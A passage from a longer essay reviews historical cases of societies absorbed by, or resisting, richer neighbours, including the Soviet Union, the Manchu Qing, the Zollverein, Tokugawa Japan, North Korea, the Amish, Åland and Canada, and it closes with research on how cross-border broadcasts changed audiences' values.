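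Beissinger also compares the communist governments that fell with the six that survived, in China, North Korea, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Cuba. Except for Albania's, those that fell either depended on Moscow or ruled federations divided along ethnic lines. The survivors had come to power independently of Moscow and could present themselves as their nations' defenders. But they had also never allowed the political freedom that Gorbachev did. Beissinger considers this the main reason they survived, and six cases are too few to determine how much nationalism also contributed.

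Nationalism explains the Soviet collapse least well in Central Asia, where few people protested and communist officials stayed in power after independence. In a flawed referendum in March 1991, 98% of voters in Turkmenistan supported keeping the union, but politicians in other capitals dissolved it by the end of the year for their own reasons.

Zubok puts the most weight on the politicians, above all Gorbachev and his rival Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia. Gorbachev would not order the killing needed to hold the Soviet Union together. Asked about this in 2006, he said that if the idea had ever entered his head, he wouldn't have been Gorbachev. Soldiers did kill protesters several times, and a bloody crackdown in January 1990 probably kept Azerbaijan from leaving with the first republics. Other officials changed sides. Leonid Kravchuk, once a party propagandist and an enemy of Ukraine's nationalists,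 took up their cause in 1990 and became Ukraine's first president.

Beissinger accepts that these choices mattered, and he thinks repression could easily have stopped the protests in 1988 or early 1989. But he disagrees with Zubok about what drove the choices. He argues that officials like Kravchuk would have had no reason to defect if protests had not already destabilized the state in one republic after another. In 1987 hardly anyone could imagine Russia claiming sovereignty against the Soviet government, but its legislature did so in June 1990 by 907 votes to 13. By the summer of 1989, with revolts under way in many places at once, even a determined leader would have found it hard to restore control, and most of the elite were unwilling to try.

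There is little evidence that Western cultural influence caused the Soviet Union's collapse, though this explanation would be the most relevant to a society worried about its neighbors. Some of Gorbachev's advisers had absorbed Western ideas, and many citizens envied Western living standards. But if envy had driven the protests, one would expect democratic and economic demands to have drawn bigger crowds. The protesters also did not take most of their methods from the West. Nationalists in the Baltic republics sent pamphlets, programs and organizers to other parts of the union, and a banner in Ukraine listed Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia and read "the next word is ours." Democracy Digest's *Why the Soviet Union collapsed* reports that Zubok finds the claim that American policy or pressure destroyed the union less persuasive than before. Western ideas could still have influenced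 a few powerful people, for instance by making Gorbachev unwilling to shoot, and a count of protests would not detect that.

On any of these accounts, the Soviet arsenal was useful only against foreigners. It could not make Russians defend a union that many of them had come to see as a burden, or make generals fight their own citizens indefinitely. A restrained society with a strong army could fail in the same way if its members stopped caring whether it lasted.

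But no richer neighbor absorbed the Soviet Union. Its republics, some of which it had taken by force, broke away largely in the name of their own languages and histories. Estonians, whose country the Soviet Union annexed in 1940, still saw themselves as a nation after half a century of foreign rule, and they regained their independence as the union collapsed.

### Conquerors who changed and customers who fought

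Wealth and power do not always set the direction of cultural change. The Manchus, a people from northeast of the Great Wall, began their conquest of China proper in 1644 and ruled it until 1912 as the Qing dynasty. They were a small minority and over time adopted much of the culture of the people they had defeated.

Historians dispute how much the Manchus were absorbed into Chinese culture. In 1967 Ping-ti Ho wrote that the Qing was China's most successful dynasty of conquest because its early rulers had systematically adopted Chinese ways. In 1996 Evelyn Rawski answered that the key to its success was the Manchus' ties to the other non-Chinese peoples of Inner Asia, whom they governed separately. Ho replied two years later with *In Defense of Sinicization*. Pei Huang took Ho's side in a 2011 book, *Re-Orienting the Manchus*. The historian Rhoads, who reviewed the book, thinks Huang proved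 less than he claimed.

Rhoads has no doubt that the Manchus changed a great deal. They learned Chinese farming from captives and refugees before the conquest, and traded at frontier markets. Later they copied Chinese ministries and laws, gave their children Chinese-style names, wrote poetry in Chinese and forgot their own language. Huang adds that they lost the military skill that had won them the country.

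Yet important differences lasted until the dynasty fell. Manchus belonged to hereditary military units called banners, and many lived in separate walled quarters. The state reserved half of all high posts for members of the banners. Manchu women refused to bind their feet. A Manchu official mourned a parent for a hundred days, while a Chinese one mourned for 27 months. The Manchus also influenced Chinese dress. They forced Chinese men to wear their hair in a queue, and Chinese men voluntarily adopted the Manchu riding jacket.

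A lecture in edX's *Manchu Identity and the Meanings of Minority Rule* explains that the rulers took up the philosophy and forms of earlier emperors partly to consolidate their power, since their subjects expected it. Ordinary imitation lacks this motive, but much of the rest looks like the majority-copying in the models of cultural change, with a few conquerors scattered among a vast population. The customs that survived longest were often ones that the state enforced or that brought privileges.

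New contributions to the debate call for some caution. Qian (2024) describes how Chinese authorities and official historians now attack the view associated with Rawski because it bears on the country's national identity and territorial claims. Historians who agree with the authorities may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence when disagreeing is risky.

The German customs union, or Zollverein, created dependence but did not produce loyalty. When it began in 1834, many German states had good reason to join. The historian Friedrich Lenger's *Zollverein* explains that in two of them, the cost of guarding the border and collecting duties had consumed practically all of the revenue. Prussia's neighbors needed its market for their exports. Rulers also liked the income, because their parliaments did not control it.

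Prussia used its position in the customs union to impose its trade policy, a clear example of the power through trade that Hirschman described. In 1862 it signed a trade treaty with France despite considerable opposition from the other members, and at the end of 1863 it gave notice that it would let the union's contracts lapse in 1865. The other members resented this but accepted Prussia's terms because they needed access to its market.

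When Prussia and Austria went to war in 1866, most of the larger members of the customs union fought for Austria, including Bavaria, Saxony and Hanover. Weapons and Warfare's *Causes of the Austro-Prussian War (1866)* says that the vast majority of German states did. *The Austria-Prussian War of 1866* warns that such counts are confused, and some smaller members, such as Oldenburg, sided with Prussia. The customs union kept operating throughout the war, so Saxony went on sharing customs revenue with Prussia while fighting against it.

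Prussia's trade power had let it dictate tariffs to its partners, but did not determine which side they fought on. Prussia won the war within weeks, annexed Hanover and several other states, and in 1871 brought the rest, without Austria, into a German Empire. Hancock describes this as economic integration deepening into political union. The order of events fits that description, but unification relied so heavily on military force that the customs union cannot explain much of it. At most, the customs union made the states easier to hold together once Prussia had beaten them.

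### Why clean cases are rare

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened in each, and choosing cases that way can make a common condition look like a powerful cause. Suppose that 200 small societies have lived beside a richer neighbor and that 10 of them lost their independence. All 10 relied on the neighbor for trade, but so did 150 of the other 190, so only about 6% of the dependent societies were absorbed. A historian who studied only the 10 would miss this. Beissinger could make this sort of correction for debt crises because economists had already counted them. Nobody has a comparable list of societies that were rich enough to tempt a neighbor, too strong to invade, and exposed to that neighbor's money and culture for a century.

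For most of history, few militarily secure states were absorbed without conquest. A state weak enough for a neighbor to buy was usually weak enough to conquer, and both sides knew it, as they did in Scotland and Hawaii. States that could defend themselves tended to be large and rich, which also made them hard for a neighbor to outgrow. Nuclear weapons and strong alliances have separated military security from size and wealth, but only since 1945. Small countries that rely on an ally can also lose its protection if the ally changes its mind, as East Germany's rulers discovered.

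Slow absorption also leaves little for historians to find. A people who marry out, move away and change languages over 150 years may have no date on which they disappeared, unlike a state whose parliament votes to dissolve it. Their descendants appear in the census as members of the larger society. If the process was peaceful and the descendants are content, they may have little reason to write about it as a loss. The famous cases therefore probably include too many that involved force and too few quiet disappearances, although they also leave out the many societies that felt the same pressures and survived.

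Judging whether a change was value erosion also requires knowing what people would have said about it beforehand, which the historical record seldom shows. Nobody polled the Scots in 1698 or asked ordinary Hawaiians in 1848 whether they wanted foreigners to buy land. Soviet citizens could not safely answer such questions until the late 1980s, and by the time pollsters were asking regularly, opinions were changing from year to year.

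## Societies that resisted absorption and what it cost them

Many societies have lived for generations beside stronger neighbors and kept their independence or their customs. Some did it through closure, meaning deliberate limits on trade, migration, media or contact. Others restricted only a few things, such as land purchases. Governments and churches usually wrote these rules down, so we know when they began and roughly what people gave up because of them. It is harder to say how much the rules helped, since nobody can observe the same society without them.

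| Society | Main restrictions | In force | What ended or threatens them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa Japan | Christianity, foreign residents, travel abroad | 1630s to 1850s | Foreign warships |
| North Korea | Foreign media, travel, private trade | Since the late 1940s | Smuggled media, reliance on Russia and China |
| The Amish | Schooling, technology | About 300 years in North America | Land prices, loss of legal exemptions |
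| Åland | Land ownership, regional voting | Since the 1920s | Migration for work, insecurity in the Baltic |
| Canada | Some media content and company ownership | Mostly since about 1970 | American economic pressure |

### Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders reached Japan in 1543, and Catholic missionaries arrived six years later. By the early 1600s the missionaries had made perhaps 300,000 converts. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who had come to power in 1603 after more than a century of civil war, feared that converts would obey foreign priests or help a foreign king. They banned Christianity nationwide in 1614. In edicts from 1633 to 1639, they barred Japanese people from going abroad, threatened to execute anyone who returned, paid informers who turned in priests, and expelled the Portuguese. When envoys from Portuguese Macau came in 1640 to ask to resume trade, officials beheaded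 61 of the party and sent the other 13 home.

Japan still traded. The shogunate let the Dutch, who had shown no interest in converting the Japanese, stay on Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbor hardly bigger than a football field. Chinese merchants also traded at Nagasaki, and a few domains traded with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu. After 1720 the shogunate let in Western books that did not discuss Christianity, and by 1774 a group of doctors had translated a Dutch anatomy textbook. The policy had become a filter, somewhat like the one some writers hope AI could apply to persuasion.

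Japan's ban on Christianity lasted for more than two centuries. Families had to register with Buddhist temples, and officials in Nagasaki made people tread on Christian images to prove they were not believers. These measures stopped the religion from spreading but did not eliminate it. In 1865 a group of villagers approached a French priest in Nagasaki and told him they shared his faith. Tens of thousands of people had kept it in secret, without priests, for over 200 years.

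Restricting trade cost Japan a moderate amount of income. The economists Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown compared Japanese prices just before the country opened with what it bought and sold afterward, and estimated in 2005 that trade would have added at most 8% or 9% to national income. Falling behind in technology probably cost Japan much more. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that British income per person was a little under twice Japan's in 1600 and almost three and a half times Japan's in 1850. Most of Asia fell behind Britain in those years, including places that traded freely with Europeans, so closure can explain only part of the gap.

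In 1640 no European power could have invaded Japan, which had large armies and plenty of guns. But the shogunate had restricted the building of large ships, and it had no navy that could stop Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy when he steamed into Edo Bay with four warships in July 1853. He came back with a bigger squadron and got a treaty in March 1854. A second treaty in 1858 opened more ports, put Americans in Japan under their own consuls' courts and fixed Japan's tariffs. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. The shogunate had fallen by 1868. The new government sent students abroad, copied Western armies and laws, and banned samurai from wearing swords.

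Closure protected Japan from missionaries, but outsiders eventually got far enough ahead to end it by force. A closed society still has to keep up with its neighbors' weapons, which is hard to do without studying its neighbors. It's not clear that the shoguns should have opened Japan earlier, though. Missionaries had been gaining ground quickly before the closure, and Spain had taken over the nearby Philippines. The closure lasted 215 years, which would have been long enough for a society that wanted only a century or two to think.

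### North Korea

North Korea's rulers have a harder task than the shoguns did, because the rival way of life belongs to people who speak the same language and in some cases are relatives. The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) gives the latest figures from South Korea's central bank, which put income per person in 2025 at 1.87 million won in the North and 52.57 million in the South. The average North Korean therefore had 3.6% as much. Because the South also has about twice as many people, its total income was 56 times as large. Around 1970 the two had roughly equal incomes per person, so the South's has since grown about six percentage points a year faster.

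These figures are rough. According to KEI's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*, North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s, and some specialists think the bank's estimates are too optimistic. If those specialists are right, the gap is even wider.

*Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), covers the years since 2014. Laws passed since 2020 forbid people to consume or share films, music and publications from "hostile" nations, or to use expressions that do not fit official ideology, which in practice means South Korean slang. The maximum penalty is death. A task force called Group 109 searches homes, computers and radios without warrants. Hardly anyone has access to the internet, and people need a permit to travel between provinces. During the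 pandemic, border guards had orders to shoot on sight.

James Heenan, who leads the UN's human rights work on North Korea, told journalists that there was credible evidence of executions. He said the crime was distributing foreign media on a certain scale, rather than merely watching South Korean dramas (UN Geneva, 2025). OHCHR relied heavily on interviews with 314 people who had left the country, and they may have been unhappier than those who stayed. Far fewer people now cross the border, so outsiders know least about the most recent years.

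Even these penalties have not fully worked. Before the pandemic, people caught with foreign media could often avoid punishment by paying a bribe. Better surveillance equipment has since made that harder, but OHCHR cites reports that North Koreans continue to watch it.

North Korea's isolation harms ordinary people most. More than 40% of them are undernourished, and escapees told the UN human rights office that some people died of hunger between 2021 and 2023, when the border was shut. Childhood vaccination rates fell from over 96% to under 42% by mid-2021, and in 2022 the country had no vaccines for routine shots. The government also cut back the private markets that had fed many families since the 1990s, especially those for grain and medicine. Floods, poor farmland, low investment and international sanctions also contributed to these hardships. But the sanctions are a response to the nuclear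 weapons that help protect the country from invasion, and the armed forces take about 16% of the state budget by the government's own count.

North Korea's economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, partly because it produced weapons for Russia. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: North Korea* (2026) describes economic decline for ordinary people in the same year. Both may be accurate, since artillery shells add to economic output without giving people more to eat.

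The North Korean state has lasted for more than 75 years, almost twice as long as East Germany. Unlike East Germany, it blocks most foreign media and has its own nuclear weapons. In 2024 it also gave up its goal of reunification, so it no longer has to tell its citizens that they and the South Koreans will one day share a country. But it is less self-sufficient than it appears. Russia pays for North Korean troops and munitions with money, food and energy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*, and might lose interest in this exchange when the war in Ukraine ends.

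Closing the country has protected North Korea's rulers, but it has probably not protected what North Koreans value. OHCHR's interviewees, especially the young, expressed a strong desire for change, and people who risk prison to see how people in neighboring countries live are probably not content with their own way of life. A government that forbids its citizens to see how others live cannot find out which way of life they would choose if they could compare.

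### The Amish

The Amish have no border, army or police, and they live inside one of the richest and most open countries in the world. They are a Protestant group whose ancestors began moving from Europe to Pennsylvania in the early 1700s. Each congregation of 20 to 40 households sets its own rules. Most do not allow members to own cars or televisions or to connect their homes to the electric grid, but members may hire a driver, and many share a telephone in a shed by the road. They speak a German dialect at home. Children finish school at about 14, after eighth grade, and decide as young adults whether to join the church through baptism. Members who leave after baptism are shunned, and even their parents may refuse to eat at the same table with them.

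Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, up 32% since 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church. Few outsiders join, so nearly all the growth comes from births.

If each couple has six children and 85% of them join, 5.1 new members replace every two parents, and the community multiplies by 2.55 in a generation. With five children, it multiplies by about 2.1. Both figures assume that everyone who joins also marries and has a family of the same size. At 2.55 per generation and 27 years between generations, the population would double every 20 years, the pace Elizabethtown College reports. The population grew more slowly in the latest year, by about 10,200 people. At that rate, doubling would take 28 years, though one year's estimate may easily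 be off.

The birth rate matters more here than the share of children who stay. A community with two children per couple would shrink even if it kept 85% of them. With six children per couple, the Amish could lose almost two-thirds of each generation without shrinking. Their rules may encourage large families as well as loyalty, but a society that copied only the limits on technology and had as few children as most rich countries now do would slowly disappear.

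The Amish way of life survived in America but not in Europe, where the last Amish congregation merged with a Mennonite one in 1937. In America the Amish found cheap land where they could settle close together. Affordable farmland is still one of their main reasons for founding new settlements, and they founded 43 in the past year. The American government was also tolerant. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from the military draft, social security and the requirement to attend school until sixteen. The Amish still depend on other Americans to defend the country and to run the hospitals they use.

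The Amish won their school exemption in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and a county court had fined three fathers $5 each for refusing to send their 14- and 15-year-olds to high school. The US Supreme Court ruled that the requirement violated the fathers' freedom of religion. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that a year or two of high school would do little to prepare a child for Amish life, and could endanger the community by taking teenagers away from it at a critical age.

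Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in part in Wisconsin v. Yoder, objected that the Court had considered only what the parents wanted. Only one of the children involved, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views. A child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the community, and might have lost the chance before being old enough to try. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a "right to an open future," which adults should protect until the children can choose for themselves. This objection should especially trouble a society that refrains from expansion to keep its options open, since it should care about its children's options too.

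Defenders of the Amish can reply that they ask each young adult to choose explicitly whether to join the church, which few other societies do, and that up to 15% decline. Young people who leave before baptism are not normally shunned, but they have only an eighth-grade education and few friends outside the church. Those who stay therefore include both devoted members and people who lacked the means to leave, and the retention rate alone doesn't show how many there are of each. A better test would be how many stayed if every 18-year-old had a high school diploma and a year's rent, but the Amish would reasonably suspect anyone who offered these of trying to draw their children away.

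### Åland

Åland is a group of Baltic islands that belongs to Finland, though most of its roughly 30,000 people speak Swedish. After Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders petitioned overwhelmingly to join Sweden. In 1921 the League of Nations gave the islands to Finland on condition that it protect the islanders' language and customs. Ten countries agreed that year to keep Åland neutral and free of troops and fortifications.

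In Finland's Åland Islands, anyone who wants to buy land outside a few planned areas normally needs either special permission or a status called right of domicile. Voting for the islands' parliament also requires right of domicile. Finnish citizens who move to Åland can get it after five years if they speak adequate Swedish, and islanders lose it if they live elsewhere for more than five years. Public schools teach in Swedish. When Finland joined the European Union in 1995, it negotiated an exception that let Åland keep these rules.

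The Åland Islands have stayed largely Swedish-speaking for a century, while the share of Swedish speakers in Finland as a whole fell from about 13% in 1900 to about 5% today. Åland's restrictions on land ownership probably helped, but so did the sea, the ferries to Stockholm and the existing Swedish-speaking majority. Swedish speakers' share of the islands' population has recently fallen too, from more than 90% in 2000 to about 85%. Many of the newcomers come from countries such as Latvia and Romania to work, and they can rent homes without owning land. Few are Finnish speakers looking for summer cottages. Models of language competition suggest that the outcome will depend on which language the newcomers' children find most useful, and for now Swedish is the language of school and most jobs.

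These limits are far less burdensome than Japan's or North Korea's, since residents can still watch foreign films and travel to Stockholm. But landowners have fewer potential buyers and presumably get lower prices, and immigrants can live on the islands for years without being able to vote for the regional parliament.

But Åland can keep its rules with little sacrifice because others provide its security. Finland must defend the islands in a war but may not station troops there in peacetime. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Finland's entry into NATO the following year, some Finns have asked whether Finland can still safely keep this arrangement. Åland's land laws also depend on Finland's goodwill, because 30,000 people could not enforce them against Finland's 5.6 million.

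### Canada

Canada has kept its independence with much weaker restrictions, next to an economy about 13 times as large. About three-quarters of its goods exports go to the United States, and these exports are worth nearly a fifth of Canada's output but little more than 1% of America's. Hirschman warned about this kind of lopsided dependence. Most Canadians also speak the same language as Americans and watch many of the same programs.

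Since 1971 Canada has required radio stations to play a minimum share of Canadian music. It also funds a public broadcaster, restricts foreign ownership of broadcasters and can review large foreign takeovers. The burden on listeners is modest, mainly taxes and hearing some songs they might not have chosen. These policies may have kept Canadian musicians in work, but they left most American culture freely available, so they can't be the main reason Canada is still a separate country.

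Values do not always converge even under these conditions. *Fire and Ice* (2003), by the Canadian pollster Michael Adams, compared surveys from the decade after Canada and the United States agreed to free trade. In 1992, 42% of Americans and 26% of Canadians agreed that the father of the family must be master in his own house. By 2000, 49% of Americans and 18% of Canadians agreed. If Canadians had simply been imitating their richer neighbor, the gap would have narrowed, though this is only one question and Adams had a thesis to defend.

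Canada is not militarily secure against the United States, and since the American invasions of 1812–14 it has relied mostly on American restraint. Donald Trump began calling it the "51st state" in late 2024, and in January 2025 he said he would use "economic force" rather than the military to annex it. He imposed tariffs on Canadian goods that March.

Canadians reacted strongly against this. In a January 2025 poll by the Angus Reid Institute, 90% said they would vote against joining the United States. The institute also found that the share who were very proud to be Canadian rose from 34% to 44% between December and February. Provincial liquor stores took American whiskey off their shelves, and by summer Canadians were making about a third fewer car trips across the border than a year earlier. The Liberal Party had trailed the Conservatives by more than 20 points in early January but won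 the April election under Mark Carney, who campaigned on standing up to Trump. Replacing the unpopular previous prime minister, Justin Trudeau, also helped the party. In a Pew survey published that July, 59% of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country.

In 1911 Canada's Liberal government negotiated lower tariffs with the United States. Champ Clark, soon to be Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said he hoped to see the American flag fly over all of British North America. The Liberals lost the election that year, and the agreement never took effect.

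Both episodes are consistent with people exaggerating their differences when they feel pressure from outsiders, a reaction that Axelrod left out of his model of culture. An open threat may therefore be a poor way to absorb a country whose people already feel distinct. Canada may still be at risk, however. National pride did not bring new customers for its cars and lumber, and polls taken within months of a threat don't measure how Canadians would feel after ten years of lower incomes. A neighbor that bought companies and hired graduates without making open threats might provoke no reaction at all.

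### Screening foreign buyers

Rich countries now defend themselves against being bought out mainly by reviewing individual purchases. President Gerald Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States in 1975, and Congress strengthened it considerably in 2018. It examines foreign takeovers, smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data, and some land purchases near military bases. The committee can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block it. Presidents had formally blocked only about ten deals by the end of 2025, but other buyers had withdrawn when they expected a refusal.

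Governments can also allow a sale but keep some of the control that would normally pass to the buyer. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for about $15 billion. President Joe Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. Donald Trump allowed it that June, and the shareholders were paid. In return, the companies gave the government a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

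The European Union has recently tightened its screening of foreign investment. Under the new rules, every member state must screen investments in areas such as critical technologies, raw materials, energy, transport and electoral infrastructure (European Commission, *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework*, 2026). The rules also cover buyers based in the EU whose ultimate owners are outside it, which makes it harder for foreign investors to avoid screening by buying through a local subsidiary. Each country still makes its own decisions (Agence Europe, *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*, 2026). Member states have until January 2028 to bring their laws into line, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

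European governments rarely block foreign investments. They handled 3,136 cases in 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). Of the investments they formally screened, they approved 86% without conditions and 9% with conditions, and prohibited 1%. This could mean that most foreign investment is harmless, or that the most worrying buyers don't apply. Either way, screening costs the economy little compared with banning foreign investment.

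The cost of resisting absorption would grow if outsiders became much richer. If a government blocks a foreign offer of $120 million for a firm worth $100 million to local buyers, the firm's owners lose $20 million. If the foreign offer is $300 million, they lose $200 million and will lobby ten times as hard for an exception.

Foreign companies can also build new plants instead of buying local firms. In *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) notes that the EU's mandatory minimum for screening foreign investment does not in principle cover new plants, although countries may choose to screen them. A draft EU law would add checks for new factories in four industries, including batteries and electric vehicles. Without such checks, a richer neighbor could build a factory in the country and put every local carmaker out of business without buying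 any of them.

Both systems are designed to protect security and public order, not a way of life. They usually wouldn't stop a company from buying every fisherman's cottage along a coast, because cottages are not critical technology. Denmark was worried enough about such purchases to secure a protocol to the EU's treaties that lets it keep its limits on who may buy a second home there.

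## What foreign broadcasts did to their audiences

Radio and television signals cross borders without anyone's permission, but hills and distance can block them. A foreign channel may therefore come in clearly in one village and not at all in the next, for reasons unrelated to what the villagers believe. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, in which an accident of geography or policy takes the place of random assignment.

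People choose what to watch. If viewers of a foreign channel dislike their government, the channel may have turned them against it, or they may have tuned in because they already disliked it. Studies can avoid this problem by comparing places that happened to receive the signal with places that did not, as long as the two groups are otherwise much alike.

### West German television in East Germany

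Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal from most people around Dresden, in the southeast. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this difference to find out how the programs affected support for the communist government. They analyzed a survey of 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults, that a state research institute had conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. The institute gave unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn, so people had some reason to answer honestly.

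Viewers and nonviewers expressed almost the same support for the regime, but they had chosen whether to watch, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts. In the Dresden district, 32% of people watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 98% elsewhere, a difference of 66 percentage points. Suppose that people elsewhere felt more attached to East Germany by an average of 0.14 points on a four-point scale. If television alone caused this gap, it came entirely from the 66% who watched because they could, so watching raised their attachment by an average of 0.14/0.66, or about 0.21 points.

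West German television made young East Germans more supportive of the communist regime. After adjusting for factors such as age and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller estimated that it raised support by 0.19 to 0.26 points on three questions about the regime, an increase of 11% to 15%. The most likely reason is that it gave them something to do in the evening. It raised their satisfaction with their leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have put some of them off the West by showing crime and unemployment, but the evidence for that was weaker.

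The main weakness is that nearly everyone without reception lived in the Dresden district, so anything else peculiar to Dresden could look like an effect of television. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden resembled the other districts in housing, jobs and pollution, and in how it had voted in 1946. They got similar results from a 1984 survey, and from 167 people in Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception averaged 6.0 applications to emigrate per 1,000 residents a year, and counties with at least some reception averaged 2.8. The pattern across districts is less clear, because Dresden had the most applications in 1988 but East Berlin, where people could easily watch western channels, came second.

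East Germany's rulers eventually came to tolerate Western television. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, party youth squads tore down hundreds of antennas that pointed west, but people hated these campaigns and the party soon gave them up. In the 1980s the residents of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish. The mayor and local party officials begged the state to leave it alone, reporting that the townspeople were much more content and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. The officials also had an interest in keeping the dish, since they would have faced the town's anger if it came down. In August 1988 the country's leaders legalized most private dishes. The wall opened fifteen months later, so any contentment television had produced was not enough to keep them in power.

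West German news showed East Germans the 1989 demonstrations, which East German news ignored. This might have helped bring the government down by showing people that others were protesting, but Kern compared areas with and without reception and concluded that it had not helped spread the protests, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). A later study by Kern and two colleagues also found no evidence of this effect, and *How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, warns against broad claims that media can set off collective action. However, comparing areas by reception could miss an effect of television because Dresden, which lacked reception, had a special reason to protest. In early October 1989, trains carrying refugees to the West passed through the city, and thousands of people fought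 with police around the station. This may have drawn people into the streets who had never seen western news.

*Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs* (Hennighausen, 2012) combined surveys from the late 1980s with a study that interviewed the same Germans repeatedly through the 1990s. It found that East Germans who had been able to watch western television were more inclined to believe that effort, rather than luck, determines success in life. The difference seemed to persist for up to ten years after reunification. It might partly reflect how people in each area fared in the new economy, since people who have just lost a job may think more about luck.

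In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni studied what East Germans bought once they could shop freely. Those from areas with western television spent no more overall but favored the kinds of goods that western channels had advertised heavily before reunification. In a dissertation, Hartmann found that western television also made viewers less xenophobic and more concerned about pollution.

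Researchers have used a single map of television signals to study support for the regime, protest, emigration, work, shopping, foreigners and pollution, and Bernini recently used it to study schooling. These studies are not fully independent, because a peculiarity of Dresden could distort all of them. Researchers who test enough outcomes will also find some differences by chance.

If the findings are right, though, people can become more content with their own government while absorbing a neighbor's ideas about work and what is worth buying. This matters for a restrained society because a government that asked its citizens only whether they were satisfied would see good results and miss the change in their ideas.

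### Broadcasts from a hostile neighbor

A neighboring country's broadcasts may have a very different effect on people who remember fighting that country. Croatia and Serbia fought a war from 1991 to 1995 that killed about 20,000 people. Serbian public radio is intended for listeners in Serbia, but it also reaches some Croatian villages near the border. Croats can understand Serbian, and many tune in, apparently in part to hear singers they liked before Yugoslavia broke up.

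DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, took a portable radio to the center of 139 Croatian villages to check whether they could hear Serbian stations. In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties, which were hostile to Serbs, averaged about 7% of the vote and did 2.3 percentage points better in villages with reception than in those without. Villages with reception were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the center.

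To estimate how many people listened, DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed nine villages. Turnout was 56%, so 2.3 percentage points of the vote equalled about 1.3 of every 100 eligible voters. Reception added about 31 listeners per 100 people, so roughly 4% of the extra listeners changed their vote. A second method, based on calculated signal strength, gave just under 3%. Both figures are low compared with those in other media research. They are also rough, because the listener estimate comes from only 70 interviews.

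Only 16 of the 139 villages had reception, so a few unusual villages could have influenced the result. This is less likely because the effect also appeared in a larger set of 417 villages, and because Hungarian stations, whose language few Croats understand, made no difference in the villages they reached. In an experiment, DellaVigna and colleagues also randomly assigned 80 Croatian students to listen to about 15 minutes of radio. Those who heard Serbian public radio, including a song about a paramilitary commander accused of war crimes, rated Serbs less favorably afterward and were less willing to work with one. Their opinions of Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. A more neutral Serbian station had a smaller effect. The students answered as soon as the recording ended, so the experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

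This kind of backlash makes absorption less likely, much as Trump's threats made Canadians prouder of being Canadian. But a society's values can still change while it resists absorption. The extreme parties seem to have won voters mainly from the moderate nationalists, so foreign radio had changed what some Croats wanted, perhaps in a direction that neither they nor the broadcasters intended. Moderate Croats might well have regarded this as value erosion.

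Russian television moved some Ukrainians toward Russia and others away from it. Its analog signal reached some Ukrainian towns near the border but not others close by. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared how these places voted in the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea, and surveyed voters. People who had supported pro-Russian candidates were more likely to do so again if they could receive the broadcasts. People who already disliked Russia either did not respond or turned further against it. Most people in the area had been sympathetic to Russia, so pro-Russian politicians gained overall. The survey showed that the broadcasts had changed attitudes rather than simply bringing more sympathizers out to vote.

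The same broadcast could help a neighboring country in one town and hurt it in the next. Suppose it raises the vote for the neighbor's favored party by 6 percentage points among sympathizers and lowers it by 4 points among everyone else. The party would then gain 3 points in a town where 70% are sympathizers and lose 2 points in a town where 20% are. A society worried about foreign media should consider how many of its members already sympathize with the neighbor, because the average effect across the country could be close to zero even if the broadcast pushes the two groups in opposite directions.

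Both elections took place within months of the annexation, when nearly everyone was thinking about Russia, and the effect may have been different in a quieter year. People could also vote for a pro-Russian party without wanting to live under Russian rule. The border city of Kharkiv resisted fiercely when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

### Cable television in Indian villages

Entertainment can change values without any political message. In the early 2000s, cable television was spreading through rural India. It brought serials about city families in which women often had more education and freedom than women in the villages. Most of the programming came from India's own cities, but city life was nearly as unfamiliar to many villagers as life in a foreign country.

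*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster 2007) used three years of annual survey data from 2,700 households in 180 villages. Cable reached 21 of the villages for the first time during the survey. The study compared how women's answers changed in those villages with how they changed in the other villages. After cable arrived, women reported more say over their own lives, were less likely to accept wife beating, and were less likely to want their next child to be a son. They also had fewer children, and more girls went to school. Some of the effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education.

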